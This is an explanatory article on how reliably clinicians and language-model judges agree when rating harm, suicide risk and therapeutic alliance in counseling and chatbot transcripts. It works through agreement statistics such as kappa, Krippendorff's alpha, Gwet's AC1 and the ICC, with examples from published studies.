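# How reliably can humans and models judge harm in counseling transcripts?

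## What is being judged, and how is agreement measured?

Research on counseling depends on people who read or listen to conversations and score them. Anyone who scores a transcript is a rater, and a rubric is the written criteria and scale the rater applies. Psychologists have long used such ratings to study therapy between two people. Now that many people take their troubles to chatbots, researchers and developers rate those conversations in the same way, and they have begun to use language models as raters. How informative the scores are depends in part on inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent raters give the same scores to the same material.

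In an invented case, a woman tells a counseling chatbot that she has barely slept since her divorce hearing. Some nights she thinks it would be easier not to wake up, but she says she would never do anything because of her children. The chatbot replies that weeks without sleep would wear anyone down, thanks her for sharing the thought, and asks what the nights are like and what gets her through to morning. One clinician rates the reply unsafe because the woman voiced a wish to be dead and the chatbot neither asked her directly about suicide nor gave her a crisis number. Another rates it acceptable because she denied intent and named a reason for living, and the open question keeps her talking when a hotline number might have ended the conversation. Neither clinician has misread the exchange. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, interviewed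 psychiatrists who had rated chatbot replies and traced their disagreements to differing clinical philosophies, one prioritizing safety and another engagement. Measuring how often raters agree is a separate problem from deciding whether such contested items have a correct answer.

### Four judgments about one conversation

A rating of how likely the woman is to harm herself is a judgment about the client. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, asked six clinicians to read conversations between chatbots and language models that played users in distress. At the end of a long form about the chatbot's safety, each clinician also rated the user's current suicide risk as none, low, high or imminent. The chatbot's safety and the user's risk need separate ratings because a chatbot can respond well to a user at high risk or badly to one at low risk.

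Other raters assess the therapeutic alliance, which is the bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on goals and tasks. Observers can score it from a recorded session with an instrument such as the observer form of the Working Alliance Inventory, which *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* examines. Raters can also assess treatment fidelity, which is whether the therapist delivered the intended treatment (adherence) and did so skillfully (competence). *Assessing mentalization in practice* reports ratings of this kind for mentalization-based treatment, a therapy that trains patients to notice what they and other people think and feel. Raters can't score the fidelity of a general-purpose chatbot because it has no declared treatment to follow.

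Safety ratings concern what the counselor or chatbot said or left unsaid, and they can differ from the other ratings. For example, the same clinician could rate the reply to the sleepless woman highly for warmth but fail it on safety.

*Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009), part of work on a World Health Organization classification, defines harm as impairment of the body's structure or function and any ill effect arising from that, including suffering and psychological effects. It calls an event that reaches a patient without discernible injury a no-harm incident, and a circumstance or action that could cause harm a hazard. It divides errors into doing the wrong thing (commission) and failing to do the right thing (omission).

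Transcripts seldom show actual harm, because it usually happens after the client logs off. In Bentley and colleagues' material, no harm could occur because neither side of the conversation was human, so their rubric grades the potential for harm. On each of five dimensions, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human care, a reply can be rated as best practice, "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm" or "High Potential for Harm", and the worst thing the rater finds decides the grade. A chatbot that misses a hint of suicide, or recognizes it but doesn't ask about it, gets the worst rating, while one that raises a false alarm is rated only suboptimal. The reply to the sleepless woman is unsafe under this rubric, but that settles the clinicians' dispute only by definition.

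*SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbots in conversations with adolescents, separates required actions from prohibited behaviors in its scoring instructions. Raters give a pass when a prohibited behavior never appears and a fail when a required action never appears. To fail a chatbot for a missing action, a rater must first decide that the moment called for it, and may have no chatbot message to cite as evidence. Two raters can therefore disagree about whether action was needed before either has looked at the reply.

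### Language models as raters

An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a transcript and a rubric and prompted to score the transcript on each criterion. Bentley and colleagues gave their judge the same item wording that appeared on the clinicians' forms. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three models answer seven yes/no questions about chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The questions included whether a reply validated a delusion (a commission) and whether it failed to suggest professional help (an omission). They chose judges that had written none of the replies, because models tend to favor their own output, and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Some evaluators combine the scores of three or more judges by majority vote or averaging and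 call the result an LLM jury.

Evaluators use LLM judges mainly because clinicians' time is scarce. Bentley and colleagues needed 270 clinician readings to have 90 conversations read three times each. Each reading involved a conversation of up to 20 turns or 4,000 words and 30 items about safety. A developer who changes the chatbot has to collect a new set of readings. Reese and colleagues used only 16 user messages, but each human rater had to make 448 judgments because the study compared four chatbots on seven criteria. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the benchmark that Bentley and colleagues tested, presents LLM judges as necessary for fast, automated evaluation but treats whether they can replace human raters as a question for evidence. Repeatability is also easier to test with an LLM judge than with a clinician, because an evaluator can run the judge on the same transcript a hundred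 times in an evening and see how much the score varies.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same score. It can be high even when the raters ignore the transcripts. If two people each flag a random 10% of a set of transcripts as harmful, they will agree on 82% of them on average, with both flagging 1% and both clearing 81%.

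Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. For a yes/no question, Pe = p1 × p2 + (1 − p1) × (1 − p2), where p1 and p2 are the shares of transcripts that the two raters flag. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is at chance level, and negative when it is below chance.

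Kappa in this form suits two fixed raters who both score every item. Many studies have some other design. Bentley and colleagues rotated their six clinicians so that three of them read each conversation, and they reported Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of raters, missing ratings and several types of scale. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. With unordered categories, every mismatch counts the same. With an ordered scale, a distance function makes a gap of four points count more than a gap of one. Alpha drops below zero when raters of the same item differ more than random pairs would. Jafari and colleagues found a value of −0.203 for one of the qualities their psychiatrists scored.

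What the raters have to decide matters as much as who they are. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, coded 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents together with three language models. On which agreement coefficient a paper reported, the four raters reached an alpha of 0.834. On whether the coefficient suited the paper's design, they reached 0.536. The raters and the papers were the same, but one answer stands in the text and the other calls for judgment. (In 26 of the 55 papers there was no chance-corrected coefficient to find. Caban chose the papers partly to display such failings, so the proportion does not carry over to the field at large.)

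### When harm is rare

Suppose two raters read 100 transcripts and agree on 90. Their kappa depends on the base rate, which is how common the flagged event is in the transcripts. The table shows three ways of reaching 90% agreement and includes Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

| Case | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both clear | Agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
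| Harm is common | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harm is rare | 5 | 5 | 5 | 85 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| B never flags | 0 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

If two raters agree on 90% of transcripts, kappa still depends on how common harm is. When harm is common and each rater flags half the transcripts, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. When harm is rare and each flags a tenth, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. The lower kappa reflects a real difference that matters to safety evaluators. When one rater flags a transcript, the other also flags it 90% of the time in the common case but only 50% of the time in the rare case, where nearly all the agreement comes from transcripts that neither rater flagged.

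Skew in the opposite direction has the same effect. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), annotators checked an LLM judge's severity scores on 100 dialogues between clients and simulated counselors. Agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, but kappa ranged only from 0.327 to 0.387. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced between 64% and 80% agreement. The sample covered seven categories of unsafe counseling, so most dialogues were probably labeled harmful. *MHSafeEval* calls the alignment strong, which fits the percentages much better than the kappas.

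Statisticians know the pattern as the kappa paradox. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to set in once one of two outcomes makes up more than about 60% of cases, even though the evaluators are no worse at telling the outcomes apart. Few sets of ordinary chatbot conversations would be balanced enough to escape it. The remedy proposed there is AC1, the work of the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term, which for two raters and a yes/no question is

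Pe = 2q × (1 − q)

where q is the average share of items that the raters flag. This term cannot exceed 0.5. Gwet's complaint about kappa was that its own chance term can climb all the way to 1. With rare harm the new term is 0.18, and AC1 comes out at 0.88. The choice can change the verdict on actual clinicians. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, four pairs of raters agreed on 88% to 100% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. The lowest-scoring pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

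Critics answer that AC1 measures something different from kappa and cannot replace it. AC1's chance term is an expected rate of disagreement, while kappa's is an expected rate of agreement. For a fixed percentage agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the base rate moves away from one half, while kappa falls. AC1 is also not necessarily zero when two sets of ratings are unrelated. In the last row of the table, AC1 is 0.89 even though rater B clears everything and detects no harm, which is alarming if the measure is used to evaluate an automated safety judge.

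In one experiment, however, the simpler statistics performed better. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, had more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen, where the researchers knew every right answer. From the ratings they assembled 384 sessions that varied in difficulty, number of categories and how lopsided the answers were. Percent agreement tracked true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation, though it overestimated it by 13 points on average. AC1 accounted for 72%, and kappa and alpha for 31% each. As the split between answers went from 50/50 to 99/1, average kappa fell from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed near 0.55. AC1 rose from 0.47 to 0.66 as the number of categories increased from two to eight, although true reliability barely changed.

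This result should be discounted somewhat. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability as observed agreement minus lucky agreement, which favors percent agreement, and the length of a bar can be measured objectively, unlike the harm in a reply to a suicidal person. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a low kappa on skewed data as proof that the raters were careless. If a study reports all four cells of its agreement table, readers can calculate any of these coefficients and, more usefully, see how often the raters agreed on the transcripts that at least one of them flagged. The choice of coefficient makes little difference on balanced data. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), for example, two clinicians agreed on 74% of 50 items, with a kappa of 0.47 and an AC1 of 0.50.

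### Scores on a scale

For numerical ratings, such as empathy from 1 to 5, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variance in ratings that reflects differences between the items. In its absolute-agreement form:

ICC, single rater = Vi / (Vi + Vr + Ve)

ICC, mean of k raters = Vi / (Vi + (Vr + Ve) / k)

Vi is the variance between items, Vr is the variance from some raters being stricter overall than others, and Ve is the remaining variance. An alternative form, which measures consistency, leaves out Vr, so a rater who always scores one point below a colleague does not lower the coefficient. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used, because different forms can give quite different values for the same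 data.

Averaging several scores makes them much more reliable. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), an LLM judge scored three independent simulation runs of each scenario. The ICC was 0.75 for a single run and 0.90 for the mean of three, as the formulas predict. A study that reports only the ICC for averaged ratings describes the reliability of a panel, but its readers may plan to rely on one clinician. *Assessing mentalization in practice* reports both figures and repeats the calculation with two raters per session instead of three, which is closer to how clinics work.

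The same audit found a single-rater ICC of 0.31 among clinicians, which is not directly comparable to the judge's 0.75. The clinicians' figure measures how far different people agreed about individual turns of a conversation, while the judge's measures how consistent one model's scores for whole conversations were when the simulation was rerun. A judge with a fixed blind spot could therefore still score high. Caban objects to using inter-rater coefficients for repeated runs of a single model because there is no second rater.

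Because Vi is the numerator of the ICC, the ICC falls when the items are nearly alike, however careful the raters are. Suppose each rater's scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of half a point, a variance of 0.25. If the sessions themselves differ with a standard deviation of one point, the single-rater ICC is 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. If all the therapists are about equally good and the sessions differ with a standard deviation of only a quarter of a point, the ICC for the same raters is 0.0625 / 0.3125 = 0.20.

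Borsari, Baxley and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code to Identify Client Language*, found this restriction of range in counseling sessions with veterans who had chronic pain and risky opioid use. Coders' empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were always within one point of each other, but the ICC was below 0.40. Fewer than 5% of the ratings of overall session quality were 1s or 2s, and on most of the scales at least 64% were 4s or 5s. Borsari and colleagues suggest that the low ICC may understate the coders' reliability. But it is easy for coders to come within a point of each other when most scores are 4 or 5, and the team left these ratings out of their further analyses. *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* notes that scores can be close together without distinguishing one response from another, and that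 both properties are hard to measure when the responses hardly differ.

The choice of transcripts can also raise measured agreement. Koo and Li advise using at least 30 varied items and three raters for a reliability study. A set with many obvious failures and many clearly harmless replies fits that advice and will tend to produce a high ICC, but that ICC is little evidence of how reliably raters would judge a week of ordinary, similar conversations.

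Ordinary correlation is an even looser measure of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of studies that compare LLM judges with experts, warns against treating correlation and agreement as interchangeable, because correlation concerns the ordering of scores. If a judge scores every transcript one point more leniently than a clinician does, their scores correlate perfectly even though they never match.

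### Cut-offs

Researchers usually describe the level of agreement with a verbal label. On Landis and Koch's scale, the common one for kappa, agreement is slight up to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. Landis and Koch acknowledged that these divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, and critics of AC1 add that the labels should not be applied to it. For alpha, Krippendorff asked for 0.800 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones, while Bentley and colleagues settled on 0.70. Koo and Li state that no standard values exist for the ICC, but call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. Borsari and colleagues use a different scale and describe an ICC of 0.43 as fair, which would be poor on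 Koo and Li's scale.

The cutoffs for labeling agreement are all conventions. Caban argues that Landis and Koch's scale, which grew out of behavioral research with human raters, has no special authority over AI evaluation, and proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. These thresholds are also conventions, but they take into account what is at stake. Small samples make the labels even less certain. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the kappa between the two clinicians was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.68, so their agreement could be fair, moderate or substantial.

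### Reliability and validity

Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure, and no agreement coefficient can establish it. Ten raters using Bentley and colleagues' rubric might agree perfectly that the chatbot never asked the sleepless woman about suicide, but the transcript can't show whether asking would have made her safer. Judges can also share an error that high agreement among them would not reveal. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four LLM judges were more permissive than the stricter clinician. Caban makes the same point about simulated users, since agreement about an unrealistic conversation applies only to the simulation. Low reliability limits validity because noise in the ratings limits how closely they can match anything else, including an automated judge's scores. Even when reliability is high, testing validity requires comparing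 the ratings with something other than more ratings, such as what later happened to the people in the conversations.

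## Do clinicians agree on suicide risk?

Clinicians who grade suicide risk on their own judgment often disagree, even when they all have the same information. They agree far more often about specific facts, such as whether a client has a suicide plan or has made an attempt before. Most of this research concerns patients rather than chatbot users, but the raters have much the same task of judging how much danger someone is in from what that person said.

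### Unguided judgments

Kolochowski, Kreckeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of Suicide Risk Estimates*, gave 256 psychotherapists and psychology students 24 written case vignettes, each describing a patient at low, moderate, severe or extreme risk. Participants chose a level without a checklist or scoring rules. Agreement, measured with Gwet's AC1, was 0.44 among the psychotherapists and 0.35 among the students. If participants used the four levels equally often, these scores mean that two psychotherapists chose the same level for about 58% of the vignettes and two students for about 51%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

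Participants rated the vignettes again two weeks later. The AC1 between a psychotherapist's first and second ratings was 0.59, which on the same assumption means that psychotherapists repeated their earlier rating about 69% of the time. For students, the AC1 was 0.47. Some of the disagreement between psychotherapists therefore comes from individuals rating inconsistently rather than from settled differences of opinion.

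Agreement was highest on the vignettes of low and extreme risk. Torino, Delvecchio and colleagues (2026) single out moderate risk as the gray area in *Comparing structured versus unstructured suicide risk assessment*, a plan for a new experiment with vignettes from the same set. Any scale with two ends tends to produce this pattern, because a rater can only err downward on an extreme case but can err in either direction on a moderate one.

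Vignettes leave out the patient's voice and manner, and clinicians might agree more when they can see and hear the patient. In *Interrater Agreement Among Psychiatrists in Psychiatric Emergency Assessments*, Way, Allen and colleagues (1998) showed eight psychiatrists videotapes of 30 real emergency interviews (median length about 25 minutes). The psychiatrists rated each patient on scales from 0 to 7. They agreed best on psychosis and substance abuse and less well on danger to self, where some consistently gave higher ratings than others. They agreed poorly on whether to admit the patient. The variance in the admission ratings was 1.42 between patients, 0.17 between psychiatrists and 2.84 unexplained, which gives a single-rater ICC of 0.32.

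Earlier researchers had suggested that psychiatrists would agree on admission if they all had the same data. Here they had exactly the same data. Way and colleagues also checked whether poor interviews were to blame, but agreement was no better on the interviews that the psychiatrists rated more highly. They then compared the recommendations with what the hospital psychiatrist had actually done. The two matched in 55.5% of cases, and in 57.4% after the researchers dropped the recommendations that inspired least confidence. Choosing the best admission cutoff for each psychiatrist separately raised the figure only to 60.9%, so differing thresholds for admission explain little of the mismatch. (The hospital psychiatrist could also have drawn on records and relatives, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the agreement among the eight.)

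Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues (2015), in *Suicide Risk Assessments*, let the raters ask their own questions. In their study, 34 experienced social workers and 37 social work students each interviewed two standardized patients, who are people trained to play a patient consistently. After each 15-minute interview, the participant decided whether the patient needed to be hospitalized because of imminent suicide risk. For Karolina, a young woman in a sudden crisis, 30% said yes. For Margaret, a depressed middle-aged woman with a violent partner, 63% did. Two participants picked at random would agree about Karolina 58% of the time and about Margaret 53% of the time, compared with 50% if they had each tossed a coin.

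Regehr and colleagues found no significant association between participants' decisions to hospitalize Karolina and their decisions to hospitalize Margaret, so the study gives no clear evidence that some clinicians are generally more cautious than others. With only 71 participants, it could have missed a modest association. Younger participants were less likely to hospitalize Karolina, and participants with more symptoms of posttraumatic stress scored the patients as less suicidal on some of the standardized scales. Having lost a patient to suicide made no significant difference.

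Regehr and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Paterson and colleagues in which psychiatrists' and nurses' risk ratings for a single case ranged from 25% to 100%. When they assessed the same case at different times, 42% of the psychiatrists and 78% of the nurses gave significantly different ratings.

Berman, Stark and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Patient and Therapist Factors on Suicide Risk Assessment*, had 333 clinicians read two vignettes and rate both the likelihood of suicide and the need for hospitalization. The ratings varied widely, and the clinicians' estimates of risk did not always match their decisions about hospitalization. The patient's access to excess medication, a relevant factor, affected the perceived risk, but so did the clinician's own religiosity and relationship status. Researchers who ask clinicians only whether they would hospitalize someone therefore can't assume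 they have measured perceived risk.

### Facts and urgency

These results may arise because clinicians agree on what a patient said and did but disagree on how urgent it is. For example, the two clinicians who read the sleepless woman's conversation with the chatbot had the same facts but might still rate her risk differently.

An older study, *Reliability and Rationality in the Prediction of Suicide* (1982), fits this explanation. A team of mental health professionals assessed 16 patients from videotaped interviews. Their ratings were most reliable on the seriousness of past suicide attempts and least reliable when they had to forecast the risk of death from accidents, homicide or self-neglect.

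Clinicians in live emergencies also agree fairly well when they only have to say whether suicidality is present. In *Emergency medicine and psychiatry agreement on diagnosis and disposition*, 408 pairs of residents, one from each specialty, assessed emergency patients without knowing each other's conclusions. They agreed about suicidality for 82% of the patients, and at least one of them recorded it for 57%. So both recorded it for 39% and neither for 43%, which gives a kappa of about 0.64. That is well above the agreement in the studies of unguided risk levels, but when at least one resident recorded suicidality, both did only about two-thirds of the time.

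*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) reports agreement on individual risk factors as well as on overall suicide risk. The study used chats from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to the age of 25. The sample was 100 female clients aged 14 or older, with 25 at each of four risk levels. Four psychologists from the service's suicide prevention unit read each client's complete chat history and filled in the Nurses' Global Assessment of Suicide Risk, which has 16 yes/no items, such as hopelessness, a suicide plan and previous attempts. The psychologists had practiced on other cases, and between rating sessions they discussed their approach without changing earlier scores.

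The item results appear in the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring*. Krippendorff's alpha among the psychologists was 1.00 for a suicide plan, 0.88 for previous attempts and 0.84 for suicidal thoughts. It was lower for depression (0.75) and hopelessness (0.62), which a reader usually has to infer from how a client writes. Social withdrawal also calls for inference, but its alpha was 0.92. The perfect scores for widowhood and terminal illness mean little, because apparently none of these young clients was widowed or terminally ill.

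Agreement on the overall risk level was lower than on most items. Alpha was 0.91 for whether a client was at low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. As with the vignettes, agreement was lowest for the middle levels. Thomas and colleagues calculated the levels from the psychologists' item ratings instead of asking them to judge urgency, so all the disagreement about levels must have come from disagreement about items.

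The scoring rules show how this happens. Most items count for one point, but hopelessness, depression, suicide plans, recent losses and previous attempts count for three. A total of up to 4 is low risk, 5 to 8 is moderate, 9 to 11 is high, and 12 or more is very high. If two raters disagree only on hopelessness and one gives a total of 10, the other's total must be 7 or 13, which is moderate or very high. The high band is three points wide, so a disagreement on one three-point item always moves a client out of it. A client in the low band can gain three points and still be low risk, and the very high band has no upper limit.

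So the explanation is only partly right. Agreement is best on concrete events and plans, and it falls as raters have to infer more. But raters who agree about urgency can still arrive at different levels of risk, because small differences in what they noticed can add up. The social workers in Regehr and colleagues' experiment differed both on urgency and in what they noticed. After deciding whether each patient should go to hospital, they scored the patient on the Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation, which covers thoughts, plans and intent. Those scores accounted for 47% of the variance in decisions about Karolina and 24% for Margaret, so social workers who disagreed about hospital had often judged the patient's state of mind differently. But each had conducted a separate interview, and some may have filled in the scale to fit the decision they had already made.

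In the German study, the psychologists' alpha for the total score was −0.02, which Thomas and colleagues describe as systematic disagreement. This doesn't fit with the other results, since raters who mostly agree on the items should mostly agree on the totals. An earlier validation of the German scale also found an ICC of 0.90 for total scores. The negative alpha probably reflects how the researchers calculated it.

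### What structured tools change

A structured tool can improve agreement by leaving fewer decisions to the rater. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, used by clinicians worldwide, has six screening questions, instructions on when to ask the follow-ups, and a rule that converts the answers into low, moderate or high risk. Two raters who record the same answers must reach the same risk level, but they can still record different answers. Torino and colleagues describe agreement as limited, especially for intermediate risk, even though such tools are now common.

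Their experiment should show how much the Columbia scale helps. They plan to recruit at least 500 people from ten groups, ranging from psychiatrists to members of the public. Half will receive about five minutes of training and use the scale, and the rest will rely on their own judgment. Everyone will rate six vignettes and then six different ones two weeks later. Better agreement with the scale could come partly from the answer format, because people using it will choose among three levels while the others will give ratings from 1 to 9, which the researchers will then split into thirds. Torino and colleagues intend to try other cut points to see whether the results hold.

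Some structured ratings of suicidality show high agreement. In *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2026), five experienced raters interviewed four virtual patients using a standard guide and scored them on the Montgomery-Åsberg Depression Rating Scale. A language model played the patients, whose symptoms the researchers had set in advance. On the item for suicidal thoughts, scored from 0 to 6, the single-rater ICC was 0.88. This agreement is impressive given that each rater held a separate conversation, but with only four patients, the 95% confidence interval was wide (0.62 to 0.99).

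Two features of the design probably helped the raters agree. The patients ranged from mildly to severely depressed, and a wider range of severity raises an ICC. After each interview, the raters also saw the scores the researchers had programmed, which may have aligned their later ratings. Even so, their total depression scores differed from the programmed scores by an average of 5.8 points, mostly because they rated the patients as more severely ill than intended. Bossio Botero and colleagues could not tell whether the raters or the language model had exaggerated the symptoms. The item also measures suicidal thoughts, which is narrower than measuring how much danger the patient is in.

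Other tools organize the evidence but leave the final judgment to the clinician. In *Prospective Field Validation of the START:AV*, De Beuf, de Vogel and colleagues (2021) studied one of these tools in a secure residential service for Dutch adolescents. An evaluator using the START:AV rates 26 aspects of an adolescent's life, each as a strength and as a vulnerability, and notes any history of harm. Without using a formula to combine the ratings, the evaluator then judges the risk of eight outcomes, including suicide, as low, moderate or high.

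Clinicians can differ because the instructions allow them to consider how likely an outcome is, how severe its consequences would be, or both. Suicide is always severe, so an evaluator who considers severity has a reason to rate every adolescent higher than an evaluator who considers only likelihood. Low base rates also make agreement hard to interpret. The 13 trained evaluators in De Beuf and colleagues' study judged suicide risk to be low for 85% of the adolescents, moderate for 12% and high for 3%. Two people who assigned levels at random in those proportions would agree about 74% of the time.

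De Beuf and colleagues also checked how reliably people could find incidents in the daily notes on 30 of these adolescents, which is closer to a question of fact. The ICC was between 0.91 and 1.00 for most kinds of incident. They couldn't calculate an ICC for suicidal behavior because none of the 30 cases contained any.

Well-defined categories can make interpretive judgments fairly reliable. De Winter, Broekharst and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying subtypes of suicidality*, asked three psychiatrists and three nurses to read letters about 75 suicidal emergency patients and sort them by what had made each person suicidal, such as psychosis, depressive thinking or a severe loss. When raters chose a single type, the ICCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, but those figures are for the average of all six raters. The published statistics imply that the ICC for one rater would be about 0.80 for suicidality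 rooted in psychosis and only about 0.48 for suicidality that follows a loss or a blow to self-esteem. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement may also be inflated because a developer of the scheme supervised the staff who wrote the letters.

Checklists can also be reliable when used on written files. *Evaluation of the Reliability and Validity of Two Clinician-Judgment Suicide Risk Assessment* reports excellent agreement for two checklists on 85 client records from a university clinic.

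These studies suggest that clinicians agree more when they use structured assessments, but few compare structured with unguided judgment on the same cases. Besides a better tool, the raters who agreed most usually had more training, a narrower question or more varied patients.

### A language model on the helpline transcripts

Thomas and colleagues had a language model answer the same 16 questions about the same 100 German chat histories. They used a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, and tried three kinds of prompt. One contained only the question, another added worked examples, and the third asked the model to reason step by step. They ran each prompt 30 times at each of three temperatures, took the majority answer for each question, and calculated the risk level as they had for the psychologists.

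The table gives results for the prompt with examples at a temperature of zero. Sensitivity is the share of clients at a given level that the model also placed there, and specificity is the share of other clients that the model did not place there. The corrected alpha is Thomas and colleagues' own measure of agreement between the model and the psychologists, which adjusts for agreement within each group. The last column gives an ordinary kappa, calculated from the sensitivity and specificity by assuming that each level held a quarter of the clients.

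| Risk level | Alpha among psychologists | Model's sensitivity | Model's specificity | Corrected alpha | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Moderate | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| High | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Very high | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.27 |

The corrected alpha makes the model look much better than it was. Of the three prompts, the one without examples had the highest corrected alpha for high risk, at 0.67. But with that prompt the model found only 5% of the high-risk clients, and an ordinary kappa comes out at about zero. The model was perfectly consistent across its 30 runs with that prompt (an alpha of 1.00), yet it labeled about half of the clients who were above low risk as low risk, which is the error a helpline would most want to avoid.

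The model matched the psychologists closely on whether a client heard voices (corrected alphas above 0.90 for all three prompts) but poorly on hopelessness (0.24 to 0.42). The psychologists' agreement with each other followed a similar pattern, and Thomas and colleagues suggest that disagreement among them may have limited the model's performance. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the plain prompt detected only 4% of suicide plans, an item on which the psychologists agreed perfectly.

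The model also had much less to read than the psychologists, who saw complete chat histories. For each question, a retrieval system gave the model only the five excerpts that seemed most relevant, each about 500 tokens (word fragments) long. Clients at very high risk had typically sent 370 messages and received 303, so the model may often not have received the message that mentioned a plan. It also misjudged evidence it did receive. In one case, it noted that a client had confirmed having a suicide plan and then concluded that she had expressed no current suicidal thoughts.

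These scores are a poor guide to what language models can do in late 2026, because Mixtral is far behind current models, which can process much longer chats in full. The psychologists' ratings are still a useful benchmark, especially item by item. If a model gets the risk level wrong, the items show whether it missed a plan that all four psychologists had seen or rated the client's hopelessness differently.

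Many other datasets don't allow that distinction. *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention*, a 2026 overview, criticizes studies that combine suicidal thoughts, intent and behavior under broad or unstable labels. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* uses chats from an Israeli hotline and counts a chat as showing general suicide risk if a volunteer marked suicidal ideation during the chat. The researchers treat imminent risk as a separate category. To check the volunteers' labels, they had three clinical psychologists review 600 chats, 200 each from the nonsuicidal, general-risk and imminent-risk groups. Imminent risk was therefore much more common in the sample than in a hotline's ordinary traffic.

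## Do observers agree on the therapeutic alliance?

The therapeutic alliance is a relationship, and the client and therapist each have their own view of it. Trained observers of the same session usually agree fairly well on how strong the alliance looks. Clients and therapists agree much less, even though both took part. Agreement among observers therefore doesn't show that they noticed what the client felt. The same limit applies to people and models that score transcripts, because they also judge the session from outside.

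### The Working Alliance Inventory

The most common measure of the alliance is the Working Alliance Inventory (WAI), which Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published in 1989. Its three parts (bond, goals and tasks) follow the psychologist Edward Bordin's account. The full version has 12 items for each part and the short version has four. Clients and therapists fill in matching forms about their own relationship, and observers use a third form. Tichenor and Hill made the observer form in 1989 by changing the pronouns, according to *The Factor Structure of The Working Alliance Inventory in Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy* (Andrusyna, Tang and colleagues, 2001). One of the bond items on the observer form is "There is mutual trust between the client and therapist."

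When the pronouns are changed for observers, they have to infer things a client would know, such as whether the client feels appreciated. Three of the 12 observer items listed in *Understanding the Therapeutic Relationship between Counselors and Clients in Online Text-based Counseling* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) are statements about what the client believes or feels. For *The Working Alliance* (1993), Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried wrote instructions to make these inferences more uniform. Their raters judged the bond from signs such as tone of voice, empathy and the client's comfort with intimate subjects. The raters counted the client and therapist as agreeing on goals if both kept to the same general topics, even if neither stated a goal aloud. A client who quietly went along with the therapist could therefore score much like one who agreed.

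### Agreement between observers

The table gives ICCs for observers in three studies.

| Study | Material | Goals | Tasks | Bond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raue and colleagues | 31 sessions, audio with transcripts | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* | Video therapy with 10 clients | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
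| Li and colleagues (2024) | 79 text-only sessions | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.65 | – |

Most of these values are moderate or good on Koo and Li's scale. No part of the alliance is consistently the easiest to judge. Tasks had the highest ICC in Raue and colleagues' study and the lowest in the video study. The 95% confidence interval for tasks in the video study was 0.06 to 0.93, so agreement could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

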